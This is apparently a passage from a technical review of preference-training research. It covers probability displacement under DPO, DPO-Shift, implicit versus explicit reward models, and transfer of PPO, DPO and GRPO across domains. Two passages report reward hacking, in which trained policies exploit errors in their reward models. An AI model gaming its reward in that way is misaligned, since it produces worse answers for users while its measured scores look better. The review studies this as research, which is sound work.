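The source of the answers also affects how DPO training goes. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three effects: a drastic drop in the rejected answer's probability, a degradation of training into mere suppression of rejected answers, and a dispersion of probability to unseen answers. Their argument starts from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities. The derivative for the rejected answer is larger than the one for the preferred answer by a factor of

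π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)

In the three-answer example, this factor is 1.5 at the start and 10 under policy A. As the rejected answer becomes less likely, further cuts in its probability affect the loss more and more, while changes in the preferred answer's probability affect it relatively little.

Yan and colleagues contrast this with training a reward model, where the derivatives for the two scores are always equal and opposite. The contrast depends partly on using probabilities for DPO, because its derivatives with respect to the two *log*-probabilities are equal and opposite too. A firmer difference is that a reward model can lower two scores without raising a third. Probabilities must add up to one, so if DPO makes two answers less likely, some other answer must become more likely.

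They demonstrated the three effects with a small network that had four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses served as preferred answers, four served as rejected answers, and two never appeared in the preference data. At first the preferred answers gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later the preferred answers also lost probability, while the two unseen responses gained it. The decline in preferred answers was mildest when the network already gave both preferred and rejected answers a fairly high probability, 0.12 each, before DPO. This case represents on-policy data, meaning answers that the model itself would write. The network saw the same few examples for up to 2,000 passes, far more than a language model usually does, so the experiment is useful for illustrating the process.

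Yan and colleagues then trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics. For the on-policy answers, each model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For the off-policy answers, the preferred solutions came from the dataset and the rejected ones from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The table shows the percentage of solutions that GPT-4 gave the top score, averaged over held-out problems from the training source and a different mathematics benchmark.

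| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset's solution | Model's own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Model's own | Qwen's | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset's solution | Qwen's | 26.8 | 46.6 |

On-policy pairs gave the best result for both models. Using outside answers for both sides of each pair lowered the smaller, 13-billion-parameter model's score by more than five points from where it started, but raised the larger model's score by about two. Because the scores average a familiar and an unfamiliar benchmark, they can't show how much of the smaller model's drop was in-distribution.

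*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also argues that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to a mismatch between data and policy, though its theorem covers only an idealised case in which answers lie along a line. But on-policy answers are not enough to prevent displacement, since the models that came to refuse less often had trained on their own answers. In the mathematics experiment, Yan and colleagues had removed problems on which all eight solutions were good or all were bad, so the answers in each remaining pair differed clearly in quality. In most of the refusal pairs, the two answers did not differ clearly in whether they refused.

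Yan and colleagues also used the 33-billion-parameter model to compare DPO with PPO on writing poems and slogans that had to follow strict rules. DPO improved on the base model in all seven measures, and PPO scored higher than DPO in six of them. For example, the score for a poem's tone pattern rose from 0.60 to 0.75 with DPO and to 0.82 with PPO.

### Trading the margin for probability

A simple way to limit displacement is to give the rejected answer less weight in the loss. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply its log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1:

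m_f = log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − f × log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

With f = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With f = 0.5, policies A and B from the three-answer example no longer have equal losses. Policy A's loss is 0.657 and policy B's is 0.624, so the policy that makes the preferred answer more likely now has the lower loss. Policy A still has a lower loss than the reference model, however, so the change discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out.

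The drawback is a weaker separation between preferred and rejected answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that, after one training step, the preferred answer's log-probability and a smoothed version of preference accuracy each differ from their values under DPO by an amount proportional to 1 − f. The signs of these differences depend on whether updates that affect one answer also affect the other. For an SFT version of Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback's test set, the average difference was positive for the preferred answer's probability and negative for preference accuracy. A lower f therefore makes the preferred answer more likely but reduces preference accuracy.

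Their experiments provide clearer evidence of in-distribution displacement than the one-token tests do. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the average log-probability of preferred answers fell on the held-out test pairs too. Lower values of f kept these answers more likely but reduced preference accuracy. At f = 0.99, the preferred answers were noticeably more likely than under DPO, with almost no change in accuracy. Raising f above 1, to 1.05, soon made Llama 3-8B produce unreadable text.

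On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4o graded out of 10, Llama scored 5.64 after SFT and 6.51 after DPO. After DPO-Shift, it scored 6.12 with f = 0.5, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.44 with f = 0.95. Too much weight on the preferred answer's probability clearly lowered quality, but the differences near f = 1 are small and irregular. The researchers also report that DPO-Shift with f close to 1 consistently won direct comparisons with DPO. But they told the judge to consider how close each answer was to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method designed to keep such answers likely.

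### When a lower probability does no harm

A fall in the probability of one written answer is weak evidence about quality if the model can express the same content in many other ways. In the three-answer example, if the preferred answer has a quality of 2, the rejected answer 1 and the third answer 0, moving from the reference model to policy A lowers the average quality from 0.80 to 0.42. If the third answer is instead as good as the preferred one, the same move raises the average from 1.80 to 1.98. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to lowercase "yes".

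DPO-Shift gives a larger example. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives each token of a text, so higher perplexity means worse prediction. On UltraFeedback's held-out preferred answers, perplexity was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with f = 0.95. The DPO model therefore typically gave each token of those answers about a quarter of the probability that the DPO-Shift model did. Yet at that value of f, neither Llama nor Qwen 2-7B scored higher on MT-Bench with DPO-Shift than with DPO.

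Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested the relationship over whole training runs in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC. During training, they measured the log-probability of held-out preferred answers and used a reward model to compare the policy's answers to 433 prompts with those of other models. The policies did best when the preferred answers had a moderate probability, and a very large margin between preferred and rejected answers often accompanied worse output. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the results with about a quarter less error than a straight line.

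The researchers attribute the early benefit to greater diversity, since policies that gave the stored answers less probability wrote more varied text. This is a correlation, and the reward model used as the judge may be biased. Higher probability, however, was associated with better scores on two tests of factual questions. A slight fall in probability may therefore help with open-ended writing while making factual recall worse.

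Shi and colleagues also looked for signs that the preferred answer's probability had fallen too far. With DPO and IPO, the model first spread probability more evenly over its ten most likely next tokens, then less evenly, and judged quality often peaked at the turning point. With SLiC, the warning sign was a drop in the ten tokens' total probability, which made random choices more likely. Developers can track both signs without asking a judge to compare answers.

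Displacement is riskier when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers that found DPO tended to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning, and suggests that displacement is harmful there because few responses are correct. But even in mathematics, many written solutions can reach the correct result, so checking whether the model has become worse requires testing the solutions it generates, not just measuring the probability of one stored solution.

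### When DPO matches reward-based training

DPO's derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a reward and a KL penalty, and solves it for the reward. Apart from a constant for each prompt, this gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

DPO treats the policy as a reward model. DPO and exact reward-based training reach the same policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the comparisons are unlimited and connect all the answers, and the policy can represent any probability distribution over answers. Real training meets none of these conditions fully.

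Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) examine the condition on the policy's shape in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-answer pairs, so its policy usually can't represent the true reward exactly. DPO then finds the closest reward that the policy can represent, and which reward is closest depends on which answers people compared most often.

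Their example has three answers with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number, θ. The probabilities of the best, middle and worst answers are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. At θ = 0, each answer has a probability of one third, and the average reward is 2. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the middle and worst answers, and β = 1. DPO matches their true reward difference of 1 by setting θ = 1. This also lowers the best answer's probability from 0.33 to 0.09, and the average reward falls to 1.85. If most comparisons had been between the best and middle answers, DPO would have set θ = −0.5 and raised the average reward to 2.20.

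Here the loss occurs even with unlimited data, correct preference probabilities and perfect optimisation. Exact reward-based training with the true reward can't lower the average reward. The starting policy has no KL penalty, so any policy that does better on the full objective must have at least as high an average reward. This guarantee fails when the reward model is wrong, as the earlier over-optimisation experiments show.

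To reduce the problem, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each answer in the training data to account for differences in reward that the policy can't represent. They tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, where the base model scored 25.4%. After training on 80% of the questions, DPO scored 46.6% on the rest and AuxDPO scored 52.0%. When they trained on UltraFeedback instead, DPO scored 27.1% and AuxDPO scored 39.3%, and DPO fell below the base model in law and history. So on questions like those in its training data, DPO improved on the base model less than AuxDPO did, but it didn't cause the loss that is possible in the three-answer example.

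DPO can also run into difficulty when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, a case that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.20. If the preferred answer's reward is 0.2 higher and β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the preferred answer's odds relative to the rejected one by e², or about 7.4. The rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely. A policy can therefore improve on the reference model and lower the DPO loss, yet still favour the rejected answer.

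Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO and reward-based training are equivalent only if the reference model is good enough to avoid this outcome on every pair. The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, minimizing the DPO loss gives the same odds as reward-based training, even though both policies then favour the rejected answer. Their condition is more useful as a test of whether the KL penalty is weak enough for training to correct the reference model. Their method, constrained preference optimization, pushes for a larger margin than DPO, especially for pairs in which the reference model gives either answer a low probability.

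In the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary DPO still improved judged quality considerably. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 19.2% to 28.9%, and the constrained method reached 32.6%. The two methods' 90% confidence intervals nearly overlap, so the constrained method's advantage over DPO is less certain than DPO's gain over the starting model.

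## Two ways to score answers, tested on familiar and unfamiliar data

DPO's derivation shows how to use a policy as a reward model, so researchers can test how well a trained policy scores answers that other models wrote. They can then compare it with an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference pairs. In most of these tests the policy has been less accurate, in one study even on new pairs from the same source as the training data.

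### One network, two scores

PPO uses an explicit reward model. The network reads the prompt and the whole answer and produces a hidden embedding h, and a linear layer multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds the results:

r_explicit(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

where u is the list of weights. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score is the log-ratio that appears in the DPO loss:

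r_implicit(x, y) = β × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

If training doubles an answer's probability and β = 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, whether the answer was common or rare before training. Both scoring methods can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs of answers with the same loss, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. An untrained implicit model has an accuracy of exactly 50%, because the policy and the reference model are identical, so every reward is zero. An implicit model that reaches 65% has therefore improved, even if an explicit model trained on the same pairs reaches 75%.

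### Equal on familiar pairs, unequal elsewhere

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model, starting from Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and from Mistral-7B. They trained each one on Chatbot Arena, UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset, on the other two datasets, and on three more: Nectar, WebGPT (answers to questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five") and a set of Reddit post summaries.

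The two kinds fitted the training data about equally well. The table averages their accuracy, in per cent, over the three starting models.

| Training data | Familiar pairs, implicit | Familiar pairs, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
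| Average | 76.7 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 66.3 |

The averages differed by 0.1 percentage points on in-distribution data. On the out-of-distribution datasets, the explicit models were ahead by an average of 2.8 points, and they led in all nine combinations of starting model and training data, by 1.0 to 4.9 points.

Lin and colleagues report a mean drop of 3% and a maximum drop of 7% across five out-of-distribution settings. The 3% matches the gap in percentage points, since the relative loss is about 4%. The unit of the 7% is less clear. They break these results down by test dataset only for Gemma-2B, where the largest gap is 5.0 points, a relative drop of about 7%, after training on HH-RLHF and testing on Nectar. But the maximum could also come from two further experiments, reported only in charts.

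Both of those experiments used Gemma-2B and changed one thing at a time. To test a response shift, Lin and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's validation prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. To test a prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with preferences from the same group of annotators. The implicit model was less accurate under both shifts.

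One exception to the explicit model's lead was Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena, where the implicit version scored almost one point higher on both UltraFeedback and Nectar. Nectar takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so it was only partly unfamiliar to models trained on those datasets. The training runs also differed in more than the scoring rule, because the explicit models made one pass over the data and the implicit models made two at a lower learning rate. The researchers chose these settings for their accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so the comparison is a fair one between two tuned methods.

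### A gap on new pairs from the same source

A later study, *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found a large difference in-distribution as well. The researchers trained both kinds on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the trained models on 200 new UltraFeedback pairs, and then on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish. Three more tests covered mathematics and code. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

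| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, new pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Same pairs, paraphrased answers | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Same pairs, answers in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Same pairs, answers in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

On the new UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit model was more accurate in all 18 comparisons, one for each combination of starting model and random seed. Both kinds of model had ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, so the 10.6-point gap reflects a difference in generalisation. With 200 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about three points, and averaging over models doesn't remove this error because every model was tested on the same pairs. The 10.6-point gap is too large to be explained by which pairs happened to be in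 the test, but the three-point gap in French could be.

### How each score spreads to new wording

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to token-level cues. They argue that an implicit model relies more on the particular words in an answer and less on what the words mean. They analyze a single training step and, to keep the algebra manageable, hold the hidden embeddings fixed and train only the last layer. That layer is u in the explicit model and the set of token vectors in the implicit one.

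After a step on one preference pair, the explicit reward of some other answer y′ to a prompt x′ changes by

η × g × h(x′, y′) · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

Here η is the learning rate, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model still ranks the training pair wrongly. The words of y′ affect the change in its reward only through its hidden embedding. The reward rises if that embedding resembles the preferred answer's more than the rejected one's.

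In an invented example, the preferred answer is "yes", with the embedding (1, 0), and the rejected answer is "no", with (−1, 0). The words "certainly", with (0.8, 0.5), and "nope", with (−0.7, 0.4), never appear in training. The preferred embedding minus the rejected one is (2, 0). With η × g = 1, a training step on this pair raises the reward of "certainly" by 1.6 and lowers that of "nope" by 1.4, so the explicit model ranks the new words correctly.

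An implicit model computes the probability of a one-word answer from that word's vector and the hidden embedding of the prompt. A training step on "yes" and "no" changes only the vectors of those two words. The probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" may still change, because all probabilities must add up to one, but they change by the same factor. Their implicit rewards therefore stay equal, however many steps follow.

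Razin and colleagues prove the general version for answers of one token. The implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% on pairs of tokens absent from the training data, whatever the hidden embeddings are. The explicit model learns the direction that separates the preferred and rejected training answers by the widest margin, and it correctly ranks at least the new pairs that this direction ranks correctly.

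With longer answers, an implicit model can do worse than random guessing. If a new answer shares tokens with a preferred training answer, a training step on that pair tends to raise the new answer's reward. But if the two answers use different words that would fit in the same place, those words compete for probability. For example, making "my answer is yes" more likely can make "my answer is certainly" less likely, even though the two mean the same thing.

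### Testing the explanation

To test this prediction, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers always agreed, in phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected answers disagreed, in phrases such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds ranked these phrases with perfect accuracy, including with 40 new prompts. The researchers then replaced the phrases with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". With the new prompts, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to 1.9%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models were almost always scoring the wrong paraphrase higher.

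The choice of phrases may have exaggerated the effect. All the preferred paraphrases began with "My", as did half of the rejected training phrases but none of the preferred training phrases. An implicit model could therefore have scored the correct paraphrase lower because of its first word alone. The model would still be relying on a token-level cue, but with so few phrases, the 1.9% is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewording would mislead an implicit model.

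The UltraFeedback results support the explanation less directly. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers, the explicit models' accuracy fell by 6.5 points and the implicit models' by 6.7, so the gap hardly changed. Translation narrowed the gap, partly because the implicit models were already closer to 50% and their accuracy had less room to fall. These tests show that explicit models remain better after rewording, but not that rewording hurts implicit models more. Razin and colleagues suggest that the in-distribution test already works like a change of wording, because its answers resemble the training answers in meaning and structure but use different words. If so, implicit models can generalise badly to new pairs from their training source even when the subject and style stay the same.

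Length may be another surface cue. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward, using answers that DPO policies wrote to held-out prompts. Length predicted implicit reward much better for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model than for the larger ones.

### Is writing harder than judging?

Before this study, some researchers suspected a different cause. To raise an answer's implicit reward, training must raise the probability that the policy writes it. If correct answers are hard to produce but easy to check, an implicit model might score answers inaccurately because it also has to learn to write them.

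The flaw in this argument is that an implicit reward depends on a ratio of probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives a correct solution a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and training raises it to 10⁻²⁸, while incorrect solutions keep their old probabilities. The correct solution's reward rises by β × log 100, or about 4.6β, which is enough to rank it first, but the policy would still almost never generate it. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β).

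The researchers also ran a test with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points each, with a valid route as the preferred answer and an invalid one as the rejected answer. On 200 new networks, the implicit model was 99.3% accurate at telling valid routes from invalid ones, and the explicit model was 98.0% accurate. When asked to write one route for each network, the implicit model's policy produced no valid routes.

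This refutes the claim that an implicit model must learn to write correct answers before it can judge them. But the result comes from one artificial task, so the difficulty of writing may still play some part in ordinary conversation. Two other explanations failed in tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gap remained when the explicit model used the embeddings of all the answer's tokens instead of only the last, and when the implicit model's score left out the reference model.

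Results from a third kind of reward model fit the same explanation. Its score is the probability that the language model assigns to "Yes" when prompted to judge whether an answer is correct. Like an explicit model, it reads the whole answer before scoring it, and it was also more accurate than the implicit model on new UltraFeedback pairs (71.4% against 64.6%).

### Where the two studies disagree

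The studies by Lin and by Razin agree that an explicit model usually scores answers more accurately when the prompts are familiar and the answers change. They disagree about in-distribution accuracy, though less than the headline figures suggest. On UltraFeedback, the only training dataset they share, Lin and colleagues also found the explicit model ahead by about 2.6 points for both Gemma models, but found no difference for Mistral. Razin and colleagues still report a gap about four times as large.

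The amount of training data is a plausible reason. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one or two passes, while Razin and colleagues made five passes over 2,000. If implicit models learn mostly about the tokens they see, a larger dataset should help them more, because fewer test answers will use unfamiliar words. Neither study tested this by varying the number of pairs, and the two studies also used different starting models and values of β.

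The two studies conflict more sharply on unfamiliar subjects. RewardBench is a collection of tests for reward models, and its reasoning section combines the mathematics and code tests that Razin and colleagues used. In the study by Lin and colleagues, Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback was 83.0% accurate on this section with the explicit score and 71.7% with the implicit one. Averaging the two RewardBench rows in Razin and colleagues' table with equal weight gives the opposite order, 63.4% for the explicit models and 78.4% for the implicit ones. Even within Lin and colleagues' study, the order depended on the training data. The implicit model was ahead by nearly 12 points after training on Chatbot Arena but behind by five after training on HH-RLHF.

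When Razin and colleagues trained models on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs instead, both the explicit and implicit models reached about 97% accuracy on new pairs from that source. On RewardBench's mathematics test, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%, but on code the implicit models scored 74.0% and the explicit models 60.4%. On UltraFeedback, both were slightly below 50%. The researchers leave open why implicit models sometimes do better on new subjects.

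A reward model can also score well on a new subject by relying on the wrong cue. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) presents 69 distribution shifts for testing reward models. A LLaMA-30B model trained to judge Python programming answers scored 84% on questions about American history. The researchers found that such results arose partly because reward models typically favoured answers with low perplexity. The models often chose the wrong answer on examples designed to separate following an instruction from sounding like ordinary internet text.

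### From judging answers to writing them

A DPO policy may generate good answers even if its implicit reward ranks answers poorly. The implicit reward depends on how much each answer's probability has changed from its value under the reference model, while generation depends only on the policy's current probabilities. In the earlier example where the reference model strongly favoured the rejected answer, the best policy raised the preferred answer's odds about sevenfold. The implicit reward therefore ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still generates the rejected answer more often.

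Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured the preference accuracy of trained models, which depends only on the policy's probabilities. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42% on one validation set, or 54% after adjusting for length, since longer answers have lower probabilities. They don't recommend this accuracy as a measure of quality. Accuracy and win rate rose together while a model stayed close to its reference model, but they changed in opposite directions once the model had moved too far away.

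Neither accuracy accounts for answers outside the test pairs. In the earlier three-answer example, policies A and B have the same accuracy on their one pair, but policy A gives the third answer, which is not in that pair, far more often.

Experiments have also found a weak link between implicit accuracy and win rate. For IPO, Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both. Among models of the same size, there was no clear relationship. A lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate either. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs an example where the policy with the lower loss (0.51 versus 0.78) also has the lower win rate over the original model (54% versus 67%).

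Even for an explicit reward model, which exists to train or select policies, accuracy is only a partial guide to how well the resulting policy performs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between the two. One reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that rewards rose faster in reinforcement learning when the reward model's scores varied more across the starting policy's answers. The choice of answers used to measure accuracy also matters. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's answers but not on the policy's own answers were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward.

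A reward model's accuracy has a more direct effect when developers use it to label new training data. Lin and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2B, starting from a single DPO policy. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers to every prompt in a new set, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair for DPO. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the initial policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1%. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit one. Lin and colleagues reported no margin of error. Both runs began from the same policy, so the difference reflects the labels rather than the quality of the initial policy's answers.

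## Summaries and advice tested in a new domain

A single run of feedback training can lower a model's score on the kind of prompt it trained on and raise its score on another kind. After Karouzos and colleagues trained a Llama model with PPO, its win rate was about 15 points below the SFT model's on new Reddit posts, but almost 24 points above on news articles, which neither model had seen in fine-tuning.

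### Two transfers and one judge

Each experiment has a source domain, which supplies the human preferences used in training, and a target domain, for which the researchers assume no preferences exist. In the first experiment, the source is Reddit posts, with about 92,000 preference pairs, and the target is news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the second, the source is questions from the Reddit forum AskEngineers, and the target is questions from AskCulinary. This shift is smaller because both forums are on Reddit and use the same question-and-answer format.

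Karouzos and colleagues trained the pretrained models Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with SFT, PPO, GRPO and DPO. They also used KTO, which learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared the trained models' outputs with the dataset's summaries or, for advice, with the answers people had preferred. The two texts in each pair appeared in random order.

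### A loss on Reddit posts and a gain on news

The table shows win rates in per cent for models fine-tuned only on Reddit data. The gap is the Reddit win rate minus the news win rate.

| Training | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Llama, gap | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | 41.78 | 39.14 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 43.09 | 39.04 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | 48.21 | 41.70 |
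| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 51.10 | 42.80 |
| DPO without SFT | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 40.74 | 41.70 |
| SFT, then DPO | 85.17 | 38.29 | 46.88 | 41.10 | 40.10 |

The labels of the two DPO rows are uncertain. In their text, Karouzos and colleagues attribute the scores of 89.87% and 58.09% to the standard recipe, SFT followed by DPO, but the order of the rows in their results implies that the model with these scores skipped SFT. The labels above follow the row order. Under either reading, DPO beat SFT on both kinds of text with Llama, although its lead on news could be as small as 2.2 points. With OLMo, both DPO models scored about two points below SFT on Reddit.

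PPO raised Llama's win rate on news by 23.62 points over SFT, and GRPO raised it by 22.71. With GRPO, Llama improved on news without getting worse on Reddit.

Whether PPO lowered the Reddit win rate also depended on the model and the SFT data. With OLMo, PPO raised both win rates, by 5.1 points on Reddit and 2.7 on news. When Llama's SFT data mixed Reddit and news summaries, PPO on the same Reddit preferences raised its Reddit win rate from 61.56% to 62.50%. When the SFT data came only from news, PPO lowered the Reddit win rate from 66.20% to 45.10%.

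PPO may have exploited errors in its reward model, as in the over-optimisation experiments, but these results can't confirm it. Karouzos and colleagues scored only the final checkpoint of each run, so we can't tell whether the Reddit win rate rose before it fell. An earlier version of the paper lists a KL weight of 0.01 for PPO and the revised version lists 0.10, but both report the same summarisation results, so it is unclear how strongly the penalty restrained the policy. The researchers also fixed their random seeds, so the variation between runs is unknown. PPO training is known to be unstable, and a drop in performance that appears with one model and some kinds of SFT data may partly reflect a bad run.

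### Why the gap is not a loss

Karouzos and colleagues call the difference between source and target win rates the generalisation gap, and they treat a small gap as a sign of good transfer. Llama had a gap of 29.01 points before any fine-tuning, so a large gap isn't by itself evidence that training damaged the model. News prompts are more than twice as long as Reddit prompts on average, and the model's summaries are compared with a different set of reference summaries, so a 50% win rate doesn't represent the same quality in both domains.

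To see what training did, one has to look at how each win rate changed:

gap after training − gap before training = gain on source − gain on target

SFT raised Llama's win rate by 14.60 points on Reddit and 20.11 on news, so the gap between the two shrank by 5.51 points to 23.50. The better-scoring DPO model gained 44.90 points on Reddit and 42.13 on news, which left a gap of 31.78, only 2.77 points larger than Llama's original gap.

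The paper contrasts this DPO gap with GRPO's 3.79 and concludes that DPO generalised poorly, probably because it overfitted to cues specific to Reddit. But the two models had nearly the same win rate on news, 58.09% and 58.78%. The gaps differ because DPO's win rate on Reddit was 27 points higher than GRPO's. A developer who needed both kinds of summary would choose DPO on win rate alone. The concern about overfitting applies more strongly to the other DPO model, which was 25.60 points better than SFT on Reddit but only 2.22 points better on news.

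A drop in performance on the source domain can also make the gap look good. If PPO had kept the SFT model's Reddit win rate of 59.57%, its gap would have been −0.12 instead of −15.39, so nearly all of its apparent advantage on news over Reddit comes from its drop on Reddit.

The revised version of the paper also tests transfer between safety topics, from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence and physical harm. The score is the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool does not flag as unsafe. OLMo scored 12.28 points higher on violence than on cybercrime before training, and the difference was the same after SFT and PPO on cybercrime data. The difference after training is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the training transferred well.

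### Advice on engineering and cooking

The advice results changed much less. The table gives Llama's win rates in per cent after training on engineering questions. The DPO label follows the same row order as before.

| Training | Engineering | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.59 | 61.37 |
| SFT | 60.74 | 60.08 |
| SFT, then PPO | 55.10 | 58.05 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 54.89 | 62.00 |
| SFT, then DPO | 64.01 | 61.96 |

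On cooking questions, all five win rates lie within four points of one another. Karouzos and colleagues say the advice results generally stay within a band of about 3%, but the engineering results vary more. On these familiar questions, PPO and GRPO lowered the win rate by nearly six points, removing almost all of the gain from SFT. A drop of that size would exceed sampling error with 1,000 independent test prompts per model, but not with 300. It also didn't recur with OLMo, whose engineering win rate was 61.30% after SFT, 60.98% after PPO and 61.45% after GRPO. The advice experiment is therefore weak evidence of an in-distribution loss.

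Scores may also stay flat even when the model's answers have changed. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The untrained Llama answered that they flavour the gravy. The model trained on engineering preferences answered that they soak up fat, keep the bird from sticking and burning, and help prevent smoke and fire. Karouzos and colleagues report that the judge often rated such answers as helpful even when their engineering style didn't suit a cooking forum. The judge was instructed only to choose the more helpful response, so style didn't necessarily affect its ratings.

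The researchers compared the judge with people on 60 pairs of advice answers from each forum. Three volunteers, who needed no expertise in cooking or engineering, rated each forum's pairs. Excluding ties, the judge agreed with individual volunteers between 62% and 80% of the time, while the volunteers agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. The judge was about as reliable as another volunteer, but this is a low standard because two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25 and 0.30 among the volunteers.

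The check did not cover summaries, where the largest gains and losses occurred. If the judge gives higher scores to a certain length or tone, a method can gain many points by shifting its outputs towards that length or tone, and the evidence from advice can't rule this out.

### Summaries that become more alike

Feedback training also made the summaries less varied. Karouzos and colleagues had each Llama model write 16 summaries of a news article, then converted each summary into a vector that represents its meaning. They measured semantic diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between those vectors, so 16 summaries with the same meaning score close to zero.

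After SFT on Reddit data, semantic diversity was 0.46. It was lower after every kind of preference training:

| Training on Reddit data | Semantic diversity | Logical diversity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 1.08 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 1.01 |
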